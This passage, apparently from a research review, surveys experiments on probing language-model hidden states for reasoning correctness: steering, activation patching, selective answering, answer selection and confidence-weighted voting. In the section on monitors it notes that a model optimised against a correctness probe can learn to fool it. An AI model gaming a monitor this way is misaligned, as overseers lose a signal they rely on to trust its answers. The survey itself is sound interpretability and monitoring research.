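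Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction for steering Ouro, including the probe's weights, the difference between the average states of successful and unsuccessful answers, and three small trained networks that generate the steering vector. None of them changed the success rate consistently on held-out questions. Steering with one of these networks, which was trained by reinforcement learning to raise the success rate, gave 23 correct answers out of 48 (47.9%), compared with 22 (45.8%) for a random direction of the same size and 21 (43.8%) without steering. The test used only 12 held-out tasks with four answers each, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

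The pushes were also tiny, which Kirin lists as a possible reason for the failure. The strongest push along a direction of length 1 changed a typical number in the state by about 0.0003. The directions came from probes in earlier work, so Kirin has not steered along the direction that separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Kirin also tried to train the model to respond to a direction. It trained a small set of extra weights to associate adding the direction with correct answers and subtracting it with incorrect ones, and it trained a control set with the signs shuffled. Adding the direction then changed the success rate by 0.8 points with the real set (interval −3.6 to 5.0) and by −1.1 points with the control. The real set lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points, and the control set lowered it by 7.2 points.

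Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, used more exact labels. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can return to an earlier state after a bad move. A program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, so this label doesn't depend on the model's eventual answer. Probes for the final answer reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace.

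Nwadike and colleagues then steered with the probes' weights, with differences between averages, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None consistently improved the reasoning. The optimised vectors did not come from a probe, so a poor choice of direction by the probe can't be the whole explanation. A single fixed vector may be unsuited to this task, because a model can know that a position is a dead end without knowing which move leads out of it.

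### Why a good probe direction can be a poor steering direction

Suppose one number in the hidden state equals correctness plus noise, and another equals the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves correctness exactly. But correct and incorrect traces differ on average only in the first number. Steering along the probe's weights raises the first number but also lowers the second, which may disrupt later layers that use it.

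Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for both detecting a concept and steering in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The directions ranged from one that adjusts for noise, like the probe in the example, to the plain difference between the two averages. Steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not carry over to the correctness of reasoning. But in Kirin's work the probe's direction and the difference between averages had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, so the choice between them could matter there too.

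### Copying states from one run into another

For a patching test, Yuan and colleagues used problems that the model solved in some attempts and failed in others, and blended a state from a correct attempt into a new run:

(1 − α)·h_wrong + α·h_correct.

The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these problems was 65% without patching, 52% with patching at α = 0.3, 0% at α = 0.5, and 35% when the state was replaced completely. Yuan and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

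These results suggest that the patch broke the computation, because full replacement did much less harm than an even blend even though it transfers more of the correct attempt. An even blend is probably a state that the model never produces in normal use. A hidden state also carries much more than correctness, including what the model is about to write, which differs between two attempts at a problem.

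In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. This gain is probably only two problems, because all the accuracies for that model are consistent with a test on 15 problems.

Patching can also recover correct answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 25 tasks. Each task had one prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and another that asked for the answer alone. They copied states from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt. On average, 17% of the states made the Llama model answer correctly, and 28% made the Qwen model answer correctly. Nearly every question had at least one such state.

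For each question, they then averaged the states that had led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt once to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Step-by-step reasoning reached 69% and 77% and used at least ten times as many tokens. With the rotation, the models also correctly answered 64% and 70% of the questions they had got wrong with both prompts.

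This is good evidence that states from a reasoning trace can determine the answer. It isn't evidence of a general correctness signal, because the researchers built each direction from states they had already tested against the correct answer to the same question. Rotating towards the average of the failed states lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%. On a true-or-false task, Llama scored 7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The directions may therefore carry a particular answer, right or wrong. A researcher could test this by building a direction from states that all led to the same wrong answer and checking whether it produces that answer just as reliably.

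A correctness probe applies the same weights to every question, so its closest steering equivalent is a single direction shared by all the questions in a task. When Mehrafarin and Konstas steered with directions averaged over each task, mean accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than without steering. Yet a linear probe could tell the productive states from the others on held-out questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, so the productive states did share a feature that a probe could read.

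### What a failure or a success establishes

How a researcher applies a direction can greatly affect the result. Rotating once towards the average of the productive states gave Llama an accuracy of 80%, while applying the same rotation at every generated token gave 6%. Someone who tried only the repeated rotation might have concluded that these states don't influence the answer.

A failed intervention doesn't show that a probe was reading a confound. The intervention may have been too weak, too strong, applied in the wrong place or made along a direction that is useful only for detection. The failed interventions by Yuan and colleagues, Kirin, and Nwadike and colleagues do show that it is difficult to turn a readable signal into better reasoning with these methods.

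A successful intervention doesn't show that the probe tracks the content of the reasoning, because steering along a confound can also change answers. For example, a probe might respond only to how soon a solution will finish. In Kirin's first GSM8K test, most of the answers labelled wrong had run out of tokens, so using such a probe to steer towards shorter solutions could have raised the measured accuracy considerably without correcting any arithmetic.

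The shared directions of Mehrafarin and Konstas produced large gains on only two tasks, raising Llama's accuracy from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic and from 9% to 32% on GSM8K. With the answer-only prompt, the model writes about one token, but the question-specific directions made it write out short calculations on these tasks. The shared directions may have raised accuracy in the same way, by giving the model room to calculate.

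Confidence can have a similar effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions and separated wrong answers the model rarely repeated from those it almost always repeated. Steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer by 18 to 44 points for the rarely repeated errors and by 2 to 5 points for the others. It rarely corrected an error, even when the model had given the right answer in another sample. Accuracy measured only on the questions the model answered would therefore rise without any answer improving.

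The basic control is to steer along a random direction with a change of equal size. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compared steering along a probe for a model's upcoming answer with steering at right angles to it. The probe's direction changed more answers in every case, but the directions at right angles also had a noticeable effect. Without that comparison, the whole effect would seem to be specific to the probe's direction. Several random directions are better than one because their effects vary.

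Directions of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences by the same average amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The researcher should also compare length, the share of answers that hit the token limit, and token confidence with and without steering. If any of these changed along with accuracy, the researcher should train a probe for that variable and steer along its direction, strongly enough to produce the same change in the variable. For example, if steering along the correctness direction improves accuracy no more than steering along a length direction, the experiment gives no evidence that the correctness direction contains anything beyond length.

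### Whether a monitor needs a causal test

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat the signal a probe reads as a predictive diagnostic unless a matched intervention succeeds. The study needs to compare that intervention with a sham version that uses similar compute and with a run that receives only extra computation. Otherwise any improvement could come from a general disturbance or from letting the model compute for longer.

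Wang's own experiments show that interventions on hidden states can pass such a test. On a revised set of grade-school problems, removing the states that Wang had identified as carrying the reasoning lowered the score by 8.6 points more than the strongest sham removal. Patching them in raised it by 6.3 points more than random patching. Wang did not intervene along a correctness probe's direction, so these results do not offset the failed steering experiments.

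Wang's rule suits claims about how a model reasons, but a monitor only needs to predict. Yuan and colleagues compare their probe to a thermometer, which is still useful though it measures a fever and can't cure it. Kirin likewise treats deciding whether to trust a finished answer as a use in its own right, and a probe could do this well even if it had failed every steering test.

The reply applies only to a probe that isn't used in training. Kirin warns that a model optimised against a probe can learn to fool it. The probe's score may then no longer predict correctness, however well it did before. If the probe is used only for monitoring, the relevant test is whether it leads to better decisions than a rule that takes less compute.

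### Declining to answer and trying again

A system that may decline to answer can accept only the answers that a probe scores highest. The share it accepts is called coverage. Kirin tested this on 614 held-out answers to the logic questions, using the probe that read everything up to the final-answer line. At 70% coverage, 92.6% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when selection used only surface features. That is about 32 errors among 430 accepted answers instead of 50. The probe could often read a conclusion that the model had already stated, but this doesn't matter to a system that decides whether to accept an answer after the reasoning is complete.

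The gain disappeared when Kirin used the answer-free probe and a stronger baseline. The baseline included the length and confidence of each finished answer, features of the question, and how many of the other three samples agreed. Adding the probe changed the area under the curve of error rate against coverage by −0.0004 (interval −0.0014 to 0.0005) on the harder logic set. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 among answers that all the other samples agreed with, but only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong. The probe's remaining advantage is that it needs only the first 48 tokens, while measuring agreement requires several finished answers.

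A low probe score could also prompt another attempt. Yuan and colleagues asked models to review their solutions, and reviewing every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Letting the probe choose between the original and revised answers left accuracy unchanged, at 60% and 70% for the two models. When the researchers requested a review only for answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. No probe could have gained more by triggering reviews, so the result reflects a weak review prompt more than a weak probe.

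Kirin tested a similar decision about computation, using a probe on the prompt to choose how many loops to run for each question. This did not clearly beat randomly assigning the same mix of loop counts to questions at any of 19 budgets. The comparison used only 50 held-out questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### Choosing among several answers

Choosing among answers to the same question is a harder test, because a score that reflects only how hard the question is can't help. Kirin's probe chose one of four finished answers, and Yuan and colleagues' probe chose one of twelve. Kirin's rows below include only questions with both right and wrong answers, so perfect selection would score 100%.

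| Test | Random choice | Probe | Simple alternative | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin, 39 questions, some answers unparseable | 59% | 87% | 90%, surface features | 100% |
| Kirin, 32 questions, all answers parseable | 65% | 84% | 75%, surface features | 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model | 56% | 62% | 75%, majority vote | 88% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | 72% | 70% | 75%, majority vote | 91% |

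The probe's result in the top row is less impressive when compared with that of the surface features. In 26 of those 39 questions, avoiding an unparseable answer was enough to guarantee a correct choice. Kirin then resampled until every answer was parseable. The probe chose correctly on 27 of 32 questions and the surface features on 24, a difference of 9 percentage points with an interval from −6 to 25. The probe did better than chance, but the sample is too small to show that it beat the surface features.

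On the 3-billion-parameter model, perfect choice beat random choice by 32 points. Yuan and colleagues' probe gained only 6 of those points, despite its high AUROC across problems, while a majority vote gained 19.

A probe can also be used before the answers are finished, when voting is not yet possible. Kirin sampled six answers to each of 180 harder logic questions, kept the two that a probe scored highest after 80 tokens, and let the probe choose between them once they were complete. This gave 45.6% correct answers, while 95% of random prunings gave 43.9% or less. The early scores therefore carried some information. Finishing three answers and letting the same probe choose gave 40.6%, which is 5 points lower (interval for the difference −2.2 to 12.2), but used slightly fewer generated tokens per question (814 against 868). It is therefore unclear whether early pruning is more efficient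 than finishing three answers.

### Adding confidence to a majority vote

Even if voting beats the probe, the probe's score might still improve the vote by giving some answers more weight. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting the vote, with eight samples per problem. Six used one signal each, including a probe, and the seventh combined all six. Testing them on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote.

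None of the comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple testing. Even before correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

The arithmetic of voting helps explain the ties. If five samples give one answer and three give another, the three win only if their average weight is more than about 1.67 times that of the five. Confidence scores rarely differ that much between attempts at the same problem. Weighting also can't help on many problems, because most samples are already right or none are.

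Althoubi tested the score only as a weight on votes. Using it to discard weak samples before the vote, or voting with many more than eight samples, could give different results.
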